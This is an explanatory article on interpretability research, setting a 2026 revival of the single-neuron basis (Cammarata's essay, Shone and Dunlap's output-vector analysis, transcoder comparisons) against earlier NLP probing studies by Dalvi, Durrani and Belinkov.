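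In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence against neurons. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. He now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that both share. In his view, most apparently polysemantic neurons began with one meaning and gained related ones, as with a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

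He also revisited GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In a new random sample of 500, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates about 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

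A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks the essay defines this too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests descriptions of neurons more systematically, including by using them to predict when the neurons fire. It also compares neurons with random directions.

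Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the problem from the other end. They worked at Anthropic and looked at what a neuron adds to the model as well as what makes it fire. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$ and $w$ is its output vector, which training has fixed, the neuron changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta h = a(x)\,w.$$

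This is steering whose strength depends on the context. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron helps the model produce the name "John". A single output vector could still promote two unrelated concepts at once, but Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

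Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. The first SAE papers would have benefited from the same comparisons.

Some of the newer sparse methods may have been finding individual neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies many transcoder features that each track a single neuron. When the researchers trained transcoders from different random starting points, only these features reappeared. The others matched the layer's computation poorly but represented many interpretable concepts that the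 neurons did not. These results suggest that giving up on either neurons or learned features would lose something. They don't contradict the 82% figure, which came from SAEs on the residual stream.

### Had NLP researchers already studied neurons?

NLP researchers had studied individual neurons years earlier. In 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. They then ranked neurons by the weights that remained. Deleting the top-ranked neurons harmed the model more than deleting the lowest-ranked ones. Nadir Durrani and colleagues applied the method to BERT and similar models in 2020. They found that small groups of neurons could predict linguistic properties, and that predicting properties of word forms took fewer neurons than predicting syntax.

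In their introduction, Shone and Dunlap cite twelve works from 2020 onwards to explain why researchers moved away from neurons, but they cite neither Dalvi's paper nor Durrani's. The omission is less serious because the earlier researchers were answering a different question. Dalvi and Durrani looked for neurons that predicted a chosen property, while the 2026 researchers started with a neuron and investigated what it did. The older studies also mostly used "neuron" for a single number in the hidden state, whereas the newer ones use it for the units inside a layer that write to the hidden state.

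Other NLP work had already given a reason to look at outputs. In 2022, Omer Antverg and Belinkov warned that ranking neurons with a probe can pick out information that the model encodes but does not use. Shone and Dunlap's method deals with this problem directly, because it switches neurons off and measures what they contribute.

Reading Dalvi and Durrani might have persuaded more people to keep neurons as a baseline while training SAEs. It would not by itself have produced the 2026 results, which depended partly on language models that can examine and describe thousands of neurons. Those models did not exist in 2020.
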